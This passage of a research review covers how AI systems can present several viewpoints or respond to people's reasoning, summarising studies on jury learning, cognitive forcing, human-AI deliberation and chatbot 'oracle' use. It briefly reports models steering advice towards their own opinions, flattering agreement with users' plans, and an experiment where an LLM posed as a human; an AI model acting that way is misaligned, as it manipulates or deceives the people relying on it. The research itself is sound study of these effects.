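The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score reached only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models represented it.

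A low score doesn't always mean an answer left a view out, because people who share a view can differ on whether an answer represents it. The researchers also used one answer per model for each question, so the scores don't show how many views a designer could get by asking for each view separately.

A bland answer can easily avoid taking sides and still leave out most people's views. Across seven models, those that people in another study saw as less politically slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

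Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro on the 15 political questions, using another LLM to predict people's ratings. The three models scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.19 respectively, while the best older model scored 0.36. The predictions are only a rough guide, since the predicted score for one earlier model was 0.10 too high.

Other tests compared the models' own positions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) put 107 propositions from the Swedish election to six models. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, while Grok differed more. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models agreed on around half of the 119 positions in a survey about human nature, morality and similar subjects. Asking several companies' models may therefore add some variety, but probably less than the number of models suggests.

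*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that LLM answers covered fewer views once the user had revealed their own belief. A designer can avoid this by having the AI generate the viewpoints before the moderator types anything, unless the AI needs to know the moderator's view to argue against it.

### Asking for views that differ

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested ways to get a wider range of opinions from an LLM, using seven models and 100 open-ended questions from real users. Yao split each answer into separate opinions and measured how far apart they were in meaning.

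Giving the model a different one-sentence role each time, such as an elementary school teacher, widened the range of its output about two and a half times as much as the best of the other simple methods. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives or making its output more random made almost no difference.

More detailed roles did not reliably help. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation narrowed the range for some models, perhaps because the details triggered stereotypes. In a blind comparison of 42 pairs of answers, people judged the more detailed role's answer broader 29% of the time and the simple role's 38% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

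It also matters whether the roles can see each other's answers. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) built *Plurals*, a system in which LLMs with different personas deliberate together. In Yao's tests, detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each persona answered alone, but by only 15% when five held a discussion. Discussions still produced many opinions that separate interviews missed, so a designer who wants the widest range could use both.

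For the courage post, the roles could include the member who wrote it, a woman who reads it, a fan of the book and a moderator who has to apply the rule. Yao's measure can't show whether real people hold the resulting opinions, and it could even give implausible ones higher scores.

### Predicting what particular people would think

Training a model only on the majority's label leaves out who disagreed. An *annotator-aware model* is trained on each person's labels. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that represents a text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and each annotator as another list of the same length. The model adds the two lists and predicts that person's label from the sum.

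Training moves two annotators' lists closer together when the annotators give a text the same label and further apart when they give it different ones. It also keeps the lists small, so that a few odd labels don't produce an extreme profile. An earlier design gave each annotator a separate classifier, which worked poorly for people who had labelled few texts.

The gains were modest. On a set of tweets, each rated for offensiveness by five people, the model predicted individuals' labels with an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for a model that predicted the same majority label for everyone and 0.62 for separate classifiers. On a dataset about irony, the three approaches scored nearly the same.

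A forum may already have the data for such a model in its log of past moderation decisions. Koshy and colleagues point out that the data must show who made each judgement, but don't need to include several people's judgements of the same post.

### Choosing whose judgements count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer decide whose predicted judgements determine the result. The designer chooses the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve people, by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws annotators who match, predicts how toxic each would find a comment and averages their scores. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, along with how much the results varied between juries.

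The composition of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B find a comment toxic.

9 jurors from A and 3 from B: (9 × 70% + 3 × 30%) ÷ 12 = 60% expected to say toxic

3 jurors from A and 9 from B: (3 × 70% + 9 × 30%) ÷ 12 = 40% expected to say toxic

The expected majority flips, although the comment and everyone's opinion of it stay the same. Individual juries can still differ from the average. If jurors judge independently, about 68% of juries with nine members from A will have a majority for "toxic", 14% will have a majority against and 18% will tie. The system therefore draws many juries instead of one.

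The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a result. In this example, moving three seats from A to B produces an expected tie, and moving a fourth lowers the expected share to 47%. The moderator can then see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. Most moderators wanted a diverse jury, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data.

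On average, these juries changed 14% of decisions compared with a standard model, particularly on comments that had divided the annotators. Some of the changes may be due to differences in how the two models worked. The experiment also cannot show that the new decisions were better, because the task had no right answer.

A jury's result is still a verdict, and someone has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could deliberately leave out a relevant group, or that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. A forum that wants viewpoints instead of a verdict could show how the predicted votes split and ask people on each side for their reasons.

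### Repeated and missing views

A list of four viewpoints may contain the same point four times. For example, a woman, a teacher, a parent and a moderator might all object that a compliment implies most women aren't brave. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that LLMs overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of texts contains.

A person can check whether the viewpoints differ by hiding the roles and writing down each viewpoint's stance and main reason. If two viewpoints share both, the designer should merge them. If they share only the stance, both may be worth keeping.

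Votes provide a stricter test of whether two viewpoints differ. If nearly everyone who approves of one also approves of the other, and those who reject one reject the other, the two are probably variations on a single view. In the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

To find missing viewpoints, the designer needs a list from real people to compare with the AI's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing two measures:

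coverage = views that both people and the AI give ÷ all views that people give

validity = views that both people and the AI give ÷ all views that the AI gives

Suppose a forum's members and moderators give five different views of the courage post, and the AI gives four, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 60%, because it gave three of their five views, and its validity is 75%, because three of its own four views match. The AI may have invented the fourth view, or the forum may have asked too few people to find someone who holds it.

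Lists of viewpoints can easily leave out small groups. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* found that in open-ended writing tasks, LLM output clustered in the middle of the range of human responses and often missed the edges. A designer should ask the people most affected by a decision whether any of the viewpoints matches their own, and look at each group's answers separately.

A jury's designer can compare prediction errors between groups. In the study by Gordon and colleagues, which used a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard model's predictions differed from Black annotators' ratings by 1.12 points on average and from Asian annotators' ratings by 0.83. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. The designer can't select groups that are too small to fill their seats until there is more data.

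### Favoured views and stereotypes

An AI can include every view and still make a stronger case for one of them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that current models steer advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral scenarios and least on public policy.

A model that gives no verdict may still have a leaning. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% and Sonnet on only 4%.

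A designer can test whether a text is balanced by asking readers which view the writer seems to favour, without telling them that an AI wrote it. With three equally well-written views, about a third of readers should choose each. If 40 out of 60 choose the same one, the text probably favours it. An editor can then check whether that view has the only concrete example, or whether all the concessions appear in the other two. Shuffling the order of the views for each reader prevents the same one from always coming last.

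A model can also give one view less attention than another. In the subtle sexism study, the three newer models considered the victim in at least 82% of their answers but the perpetrator in no more than 43%. A designer who wants the moderator to see how the member might have meant the compliment should explicitly ask the model for that perspective.

An AI that speaks for a whole group risks stereotyping it. A viewpoint labelled "Women" suggests that women agree about the post. Gordon and colleagues tested how well group membership predicts a person's judgements. A model given no information about the annotators mispredicted their toxicity ratings by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a model given only their groups and 0.61 for one that also learned from each individual's past ratings.

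To check an LLM for stereotypes, a designer can compare the answers of simulated and real members of a group. If six out of ten women on a forum call a post sexist but all ten simulated women do, the simulation has left out a disagreement among women. Labelling viewpoints by their reasons also helps avoid stereotypes, because a label such as "Praise for one woman can slight the rest" describes an argument that anyone might accept or reject.

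### Too many views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three viewpoints on a question about trans rights and 19 on a question about firing government workers. A busy moderator won't read 19 viewpoints about a post. Even six viewpoints of 60 words each would take a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute.

If people open the first two viewpoints and skip the rest, there are probably too many. A better check is to hide the screen and ask people to describe each viewpoint in their own words. The designer can then reduce the number until most people can describe them all.

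Choosing which views to keep is itself a judgement. The two most popular views may leave out the people a decision affects most, while the two most extreme may misrepresent the forum. The forum could show a few views whose reasons differ most and put the others behind a link. It can also show several views only for the kinds of post on which its moderators consistently disagree.

### False balance on factual matters

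*False balance* means presenting the sides of a factual question as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. For example, if the courage phrase is in a book, an AI creates false balance by reporting that some members consider it a quotation while others think the poster made it up.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large share of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, a popular mistake counts as reasonable. The researchers reduce this problem by choosing questions about values over questions of factual recall, but their list still includes "Are there aliens?", which has a right answer even if nobody knows it.

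A designer should establish the facts first, show them above the viewpoints, and include only viewpoints consistent with them. If someone finds the phrase in the book, the claim that the member invented it must be removed, but the view that quoting it with approval still slights women can stay. Where the evidence is uncertain, the screen should show how strong it is instead of giving each side a paragraph of equal length.

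A designer can check a system for false balance by giving it 50 factual claims that reliable sources have settled and counting how often it presents them as open. A system could pass this test by never offering more than one view, so the designer should also include 50 questions on which people persistently disagree about values.

Even for questions of value, giving two views equal space may suggest that they are equally common. If nine out of ten moderators hold one of them, the screen could show this, but doing so might pressure the tenth to conform.

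### What several viewpoints do to people's decisions

No experiment appears to have measured how reading several viewpoints changes people's final judgements on questions with no right answer. The studies above test what models write, how well they predict people's judgements, or which juries people choose.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. People made a judgement, saw advice from a panel of three or five AIs, and then judged again. The tasks involved income, reoffending and dating, and the researchers could measure whether people's decisions were correct. In the income task, people's average confidence in their judgements rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when a panel of three agreed, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when the panel disagreed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

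People might respond differently to several readings of a post than to a split between AI verdicts. If moderators become less confident, that could be appropriate when careful people disagree about the post. But they might also become reluctant to remove anything, or follow the view they find most familiar.

A forum could test how AI viewpoints affect moderators' judgements by randomly giving moderators no AI help, one viewpoint or three, and recording their judgements before and after. It should also vary the order of the three viewpoints. If the order changes the decisions, moderators are responding to the layout as well as the arguments.

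## Responding to the person's own reasoning

An AI can wait until someone has formed a view and then respond to it. If a grant reviewer writes that a team is too inexperienced to fund, the AI can ask what experience is missing, point to a page the reviewer overlooked, or argue the opposite case. Having the person judge first also has its own effects, whichever of these the AI does.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

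People who judge first are harder for an AI to sway, whether it is right or wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, while the others recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The task had right answers, because at least ten experts had already examined each X-ray, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had seen it.

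The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, rarely changed an answer when it disagreed, and found it less useful. The AI was better at the task than they were, but the radiologists who saw its answers straight away did only marginally better than those who judged first, because they accepted its mistakes too. Judging first took no extra time, perhaps because the radiologists reconsidered so little.

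Order also matters when there is no right answer. *Timing Matters* (2025) studied people developing ideas for a piece of writing. Those who thought alone before using an LLM reported more autonomy and ownership than those who used it from the start. Their ideas also resembled the LLM's less, which gives some reason to believe their reports. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect on people's attitudes to products. An AI summary influenced people more when they read it before other customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. A grant panel could therefore let members read each other's comments before any AI summary of them.

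The drawback of judging first is that people get attached to their answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement, although clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement. A reviewer who misses a page and gives a proposal 2 out of 10 may dismiss an AI's 7 because the gap is so large, even though that is when the advice would be most useful. Judging first can also preserve noise. If moderators would answer differently about "hysterical" a month later, protecting today's answer has little value. And as the hiring experiment showed, arguments can still sway people who have judged first.

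### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people's habits so that they reason more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary and forcing designs for AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The task had right answers, and a simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion,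 or wait 30 seconds for it.

The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate overall. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% without it, which roughly cancelled the gain from reduced over-reliance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a delay or a button.

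People found the forcing designs more complex. Average trust was slightly lower (3.72 out of 5 compared with 3.91), but the difference could have been due to chance. The drop was clearer among people who said they enjoy thinking hard (3.56 compared with 3.89), although this group benefited most, following the AI's mistakes 57% of the time with forcing and 77% without it. Among everyone else, the fall from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

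A 30-second wait on every case would add up in routine work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

### Commenting on the person's plan

Forcing makes people think before they see the AI's advice, but the advice is the same for everyone. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that responds to what the person has written. The researchers asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. The portfolio was for a cautious 40-year-old client who was investing for ten years and wanted to spread the money across regions and industries. There was no right answer, but the researchers could measure the portfolios against the client's aims.

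Everyone first built a portfolio without AI. They then revised it twice, at two later dates in an imagined future, using a different assistant each time and in random order:

- RecommendAI suggested two to four funds when the person pressed a button.
- ExtendAI asked the person to write down which funds they planned to buy or sell and why. It returned their text with its own comments in bold after each point. The researchers told it to avoid recommending specific funds.

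One participant planned to put $2,000 into a technology fund because of the AI boom. ExtendAI added that a few large companies dominated the fund, which could make its price less stable, and suggested balancing it with other sectors or regions. The participant then decided what to buy.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Minutes spent | 8.6 | 17.5 |
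| Mental workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident before seeing the portfolio's results | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing them | 43% | 67% |

ExtendAI also led people to spread their money more evenly across countries, but RecommendAI did slightly better across industries. Reicherts and colleagues describe ExtendAI's outcomes as slightly better, but the evidence is weak because the study had 21 people, large differences between individuals and no significance tests. The difference in time is clearer, as people took about twice as long with ExtendAI, including more than eight minutes of writing.

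The evidence on ownership comes mainly from interviews. One person said ExtendAI gave them "a bit more control and agency", and another admitted to following RecommendAI without much thought. But a third person thought harder with RecommendAI because its suggestions needed checking. Satisfaction with RecommendAI fell, perhaps because people blamed it when their investments did badly, as Reicherts and colleagues suggest, or because it had made them too confident. Overall, 11 people preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

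ExtendAI applied a standard even though it did not recommend a fund, because the researchers had told it to focus on risk, return and diversification. Participants who were trying to profit from the latest economic news often ignored its comments as too general. In this task, the investor's stated aims justified the standard. If an AI comments on a grant review, someone has to decide whether it should question the reviewer about value for money, fairness or originality, which is also a subjective judgement.

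*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of AI comments on academic reviews. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, an LLM system could send them private comments. It asked them to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It did not receive the reviewer's scores.

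Judging a paper's worth is largely subjective. Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which two committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. But many of the comments were about things reviewers could check, such as whether the paper already included an experiment they had asked for.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Other researchers, who did not know which version was which, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. These reviewers had chosen to revise, so the comments might have helped the others less. Reviewers selected for feedback were also more likely to change their scores after hearing from the paper's authors, which suggests they engaged more, though the new scores weren't necessarily better.

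### Settling differences point by point

In ExtendAI, only the person revises their view. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the AI can revise its view too. In the experiment, 153 people predicted whether a university had accepted or rejected four applicants. The right answers came from a synthetic dataset, and the researchers chose hard cases, on which the AI was right about half the time.

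People in the deliberation group first said how much each part of an application, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own figures, and the system pointed out where the two sets differed most. The person could defend their own figures, question the AI's or change their mind. An LLM handled the conversation, while a separate prediction model supplied the AI's opinions and supporting data.

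The AI revised its opinion on each point with this formula:

new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. The LLM set *S* by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic.

Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to their chances, with an uncertainty of 0.2, while the person thinks they take away 5. If the person's argument scores 0.8, the two opinions get equal weight and the AI moves to +4. If the argument scores only 0.2, the AI moves to +9.4. Any argument that scores above zero moves the AI towards the person's opinion unless the two already agree, and no argument moves it away. However, a completely certain AI never moves more than halfway.

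A comparison group made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. A third group worked alone.

| | Explained recommendation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Over-reliance | 65% | 47% |
| Under-reliance | 29% | 32% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Deliberation improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance without significantly increasing under-reliance. Some of the difference might come from breaking the decision into parts, which the deliberation group did before the discussion began. It can't come from judging first, because both groups with AI did that. People working alone took 23 seconds and were not significantly more or less accurate than either group with AI.

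People who deliberated mostly kept their own opinions, and they lost little by doing so because the AI was wrong half the time. Ma and colleagues caution that the results might not hold for an AI that is usually right.

The model added 11 percentage points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 noticed a bias, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. A reply that quotes past admissions data can't settle this question of values, because the figures could describe past decisions accurately and still be an unfair reason to reject someone.

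### Recommending, analysing and objecting

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task with right answers. People working alone were right about 80% of the time. The AI was 90% accurate for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told them which. Everyone made a first choice, saw the AI's response and then made a final choice.

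The *recommender* named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The *analyser* highlighted evidence for and against all three categories and marked two as likely, much like Miller's evaluative AI. The *devil's advocate* highlighted only evidence against the person's choice and suggested an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the person.

People made the most accurate final choices with the recommender when the AI was 90% accurate. When the AI was 65% accurate, the analyser led to the highest average accuracy, but its lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. These results are consistent with the 76% break-even point implied by the house-price experiment, but each of the six groups had only about 23 people.

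The devil's advocate protected people from some of the AI's mistakes. When the person and the AI had both chosen the wrong category, a recommender would confirm the error, while the devil's advocate gave the person a reason to look again. But it also made people look again when both were right, and under-reliance rose. People were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy.

An objection may be more welcome in a group that has settled on an answer too quickly. According to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to play devil's advocate often argue superficially because they don't believe what they are saying. An AI could play the role instead. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said an LLM devil's advocate had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't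 just me who had a different opinion". Another thought it wasn't worth the energy if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM that challenges a group choosing between job applicants. The LLM must name the group's favourite, pick a rival and argue for that rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or say which qualities matter most. The second restriction suits subjective judgements because the AI can bring up a neglected candidate while the group still decides which qualities it values.

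### Five replies to one judgement

Suppose a charity applies for a grant to run a van that checks blood pressure in remote villages. A reviewer gives it 4 out of 10 and writes, "The team is inexperienced, and 300 patients is too few for the money." The table adapts each design to this case, with invented replies.

| Design | Reply to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Recommender | Fund it, 6 out of 10. The villages have no clinic, and two of the team are nurses who have run a vaccination van |
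| Analyser | For funding: the nearest clinic is two hours away, and two nurses have run a vaccination van. Against: nobody on the team has managed a budget this large, and the van would reach only 300 people |
| Devil's advocate | You are leaning towards rejection. But these 300 people have no other way to get checked, while a bigger project in a city might mostly reach people who already have a doctor |
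| Comments on the review | "The team is inexperienced": *page 4 says two nurses have run a vaccination van, so which experience is missing?* "300 patients is too few for the money": *how many would be enough, and does it matter that they have no clinic?* |
| Deliberation | You take off 3 points for experience and 3 for reach. I take off 1 and 3. We agree about reach, so let's discuss experience. Does the nurses' work on the vaccination van change your view? |

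The reviewer can check the claim about the nurses on page 4, but they can't look up whether 300 patients without a clinic are worth more than 1,000 with one. The comments and the devil's advocate both raise that question, but the devil's advocate also pushes the reviewer towards an answer.

The reviewer might then explain that the nurses have never managed a large budget. If the AI's uncertainty and the strength of this argument are both 0.5, the formula moves the AI from deducting 1 point to deducting 2. The reviewer, who had missed page 4, might also settle on 2, so that both give the proposal 5 out of 10. But a system that looks only for disagreement won't examine assumptions that both sides share. Here, the AI and the reviewer never discussed whether reaching 300 people is enough, because they agreed about it from the start.

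### How these designs fail

An AI that works on someone's reasoning may polish a poor first idea. Suppose the application doesn't explain who will treat patients whose blood pressure is too high, and the reviewer hasn't noticed. The AI's comments on the reviewer's two sentences could make both objections clearer without mentioning this gap. The ICLR system had the same limitation because the researchers did not want it to suggest new ideas. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) concludes from a mathematical model, not an experiment, that having AI build on a person's work becomes more valuable as that work gets better. A designer could have the AI finish by naming one important consideration the person left out.

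The AI may also agree too readily. Several people felt that ExtendAI mainly confirmed their plans, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Some found its tone too positive, a common fault in chatbots. People who were still undecided got more out of its comments than those who already had a detailed plan, which is a reason to ask for a rough note instead of a finished argument. In the deliberation experiment, 11 of the 48 people thought the AI changed its opinion too much, and 13 weren't sure why or how it had changed.

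A designer can test whether an AI agrees too readily with people's reasoning by writing two equally careful reviews of the same proposal, one recommending funding and one recommending rejection. If the AI tells both reviewers their reasoning is sound and raises no serious objection to either, it is probably responding to their confidence more than to the proposal. It also helps to leave the AI's original opinion on screen and show which argument changed it.

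An AI playing devil's advocate has to object even when it has nothing useful to say. People may learn to ignore it, or may drop a sound judgement because the objection is well written. Designers could let the AI say that it found no strong objection, and require any objection to cite something in the proposal.

This can tire people out. Deliberation took about 200 seconds longer per decision than a recommendation, which would add more than eleven hours to a queue of two hundred reports. Some of ExtendAI's users were annoyed at having to type out their whole plan and suggested giving a short reason for each fund instead. Comments are easier to fit into work that already involves writing. ICLR's reviewers had to write reviews anyway, and the system took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review. A funder could offer comments on every review and save point-by-point discussion for proposals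 near the cut-off, where a one-point change in score can decide who gets funded.

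## Answering people who ask a chatbot what to do

Many people ask a chatbot about a personal decision, such as whether to quit their job, without giving any of their own reasoning. They want an answer, but there is no ground truth, because the answer depends on what they value and on things nobody knows yet, such as how the next job will turn out. The chatbot has to supply some of those values itself to give a verdict, but withholding a verdict denies people what they asked for.

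In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots to the oracles of ancient Greece. They argue that people gained less from an oracle's reply than from putting the question into words and noticing how they felt about the answer. A coin toss can work the same way. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin comes up "stay" has learned that they would rather leave.

People had to interpret an oracle's vague reply, but a chatbot gives a specific, confident answer at any hour, which leaves them less to work out for themselves. It rarely asks a clarifying question, so it tends to fill in whatever the person left out. It may also lean towards the answer the person seems to want, which a coin toss can't do. Since millions of people consult the same few models, the companies behind them could gain a good deal of influence over how people live.

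A designer could try to recover the benefit of a coin toss by having the chatbot ask, "If I told you to stay, would you be relieved or disappointed?" Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Four pairs of requests

Cheng and colleagues sorted people's messages by what they asked the AI to do. They found four tasks, two about beliefs and two about actions. Each task has two possible roles for the AI. It can settle the matter itself, which they call *oracle use*, or help the person settle it.

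| What the person wants to do | The AI settles it | The AI helps the person settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judge whether something is right or fair | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
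| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Express themselves to others | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

An AI acting as interpreter, evaluator or decision-maker gives a verdict. When it ghost-writes a message, it decides what the person tells a friend and what they leave out, though that isn't exactly a verdict. Cheng and colleagues counted only personal writing of this kind and excluded fiction, technical writing and impersonal business letters.

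One decision can involve several roles for the chatbot. Someone unhappy at work might ask it whether their manager's criticism was unfair (evaluator), whether to quit (decision-maker) and what else they could try first (strategist), then ask it to shorten their resignation letter while keeping it in their own words (editor).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM, sorted the messages. To check its labels, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages as one of the eight roles or "not applicable". One agreed with the LLM on 72% of them and the other on 74%. The annotators agreed with each other about as much as with the LLM (a kappa of 0.67). Some of the disagreement arose because a message can fit more than one role.

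The labels describe how people word a request, which is weak evidence of what they want. Someone hoping for a few ideas may still type "What should I do about my boss?" because it is quick. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure what people did with the answers, so their figures count requests for verdicts but can't show how far people relied on them.

### Requests for verdicts over time

People seldom ask a chatbot for several perspectives on a situation. Cheng and colleagues sorted messages from two public collections: ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and conversations that 1,058 people had with newer models in 2026. In both, when users asked about understanding people or judging right and wrong, they asked the AI to settle the matter more than 90% of the time. When they asked what to do, they requested a decision about 45% of the time and options or likely consequences the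 rest of the time. A chatbot that offers other perspectives only on request will therefore rarely offer them.

To follow the same people over a longer period, the researchers built a tool that sorts a person's chat history and shares only the labels, dates and totals. Fifty-two people in the United States used it to donate data on 140,834 messages sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026.

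Within each person's history, the odds that a personal question was a request for the AI to settle the matter rose by 40% a year (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). If half of someone's personal questions were such requests in one year, the share would be 58% the next year (odds of 1.4 to 1) and 66% the year after (1.96 to 1).

However, oracle requests did not clearly rise as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.09, which could be due to chance). This overall result combines two opposite trends.

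| Kind of request | Measured as a share of | Odds ratio per year |
|---|---|---|
| All oracle requests | Personal questions | 1.40 |
| Interpreter | Personal questions | 1.76 |
| Decision-maker | Personal questions | 1.24 |
| Strategist | Personal questions | 0.81 |
| All oracle requests | All messages | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Oracle requests without ghost-writing | All messages | 1.30 |

Over time, people asked chatbots to ghost-write messages less often and asked what someone meant or what to do more often. The number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year. A typical donor's oracle requests grew slightly faster, by a factor of 2.27 a year, but still took up about the same share of their conversations.

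These people aren't typical of the public. Of 932 who started the survey, only 139 regularly used AI for personal matters and had enough past conversations, and only 52 of those completed the study. The older public collection showed no overall rise in oracle requests, although it covers just over a year. The models also changed between 2022 and 2026. People may have started asking for more decisions because newer models were more willing to make them, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't fully separate changes in the models from changes in what people asked for.

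### How people see their own use

Before uploading their data, the donors ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used most. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" third, but it came first in their data. They ranked "deliberator", in which the AI lays out considerations without judging, second, when it was second to last in the data.

People mostly erred by underrating the oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Some of this gap may be because people understood the role descriptions differently from the LLM that sorted their messages.

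After seeing the results, 35 of the 52 people expressed surprise. One knew they used AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" Another noticed that they asked for decisions mainly under stress and went back to working things out for themselves when they were less stressed. When the researchers asked what one change they would make, 19 people said they would ask the AI to settle fewer things for them.

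The researchers took care not to suggest that oracle use was harmful, but the tool described the two styles as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. Almost everyone accepted the tool's analysis as accurate, even though expert annotators had disagreed with the LLM on about a quarter of individual messages. The totals could still be roughly right if the errors cancelled out, but some donors may also have been accepting an AI's verdict about themselves.

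Their other answers give little support for a chatbot that never offers a verdict. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 of the 52 wanted direction and help with their own thinking equally. Another 22 leaned towards help reaching their own conclusion, and six towards being told what to do. Twenty-five thought they used AI the right amount, while 23 said they used it more than they would like.

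### Asking an AI and asking a person

People may ask a chatbot for verdicts because they expect it to be more objective than a friend. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 520 people who each had a real decision to make about work or relationships. Participants wrote down which way they were leaning and drafted a first message. The researchers told some that they would discuss the decision with an AI, and the others that they would discuss it with another participant.

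Both groups were talking to an LLM. For the second group, the researchers instructed it to pose as a human participant and added delays to make this believable.

| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were oracle requests | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who sent at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Second messages that were oracle requests | 16.9% | 7.9% |

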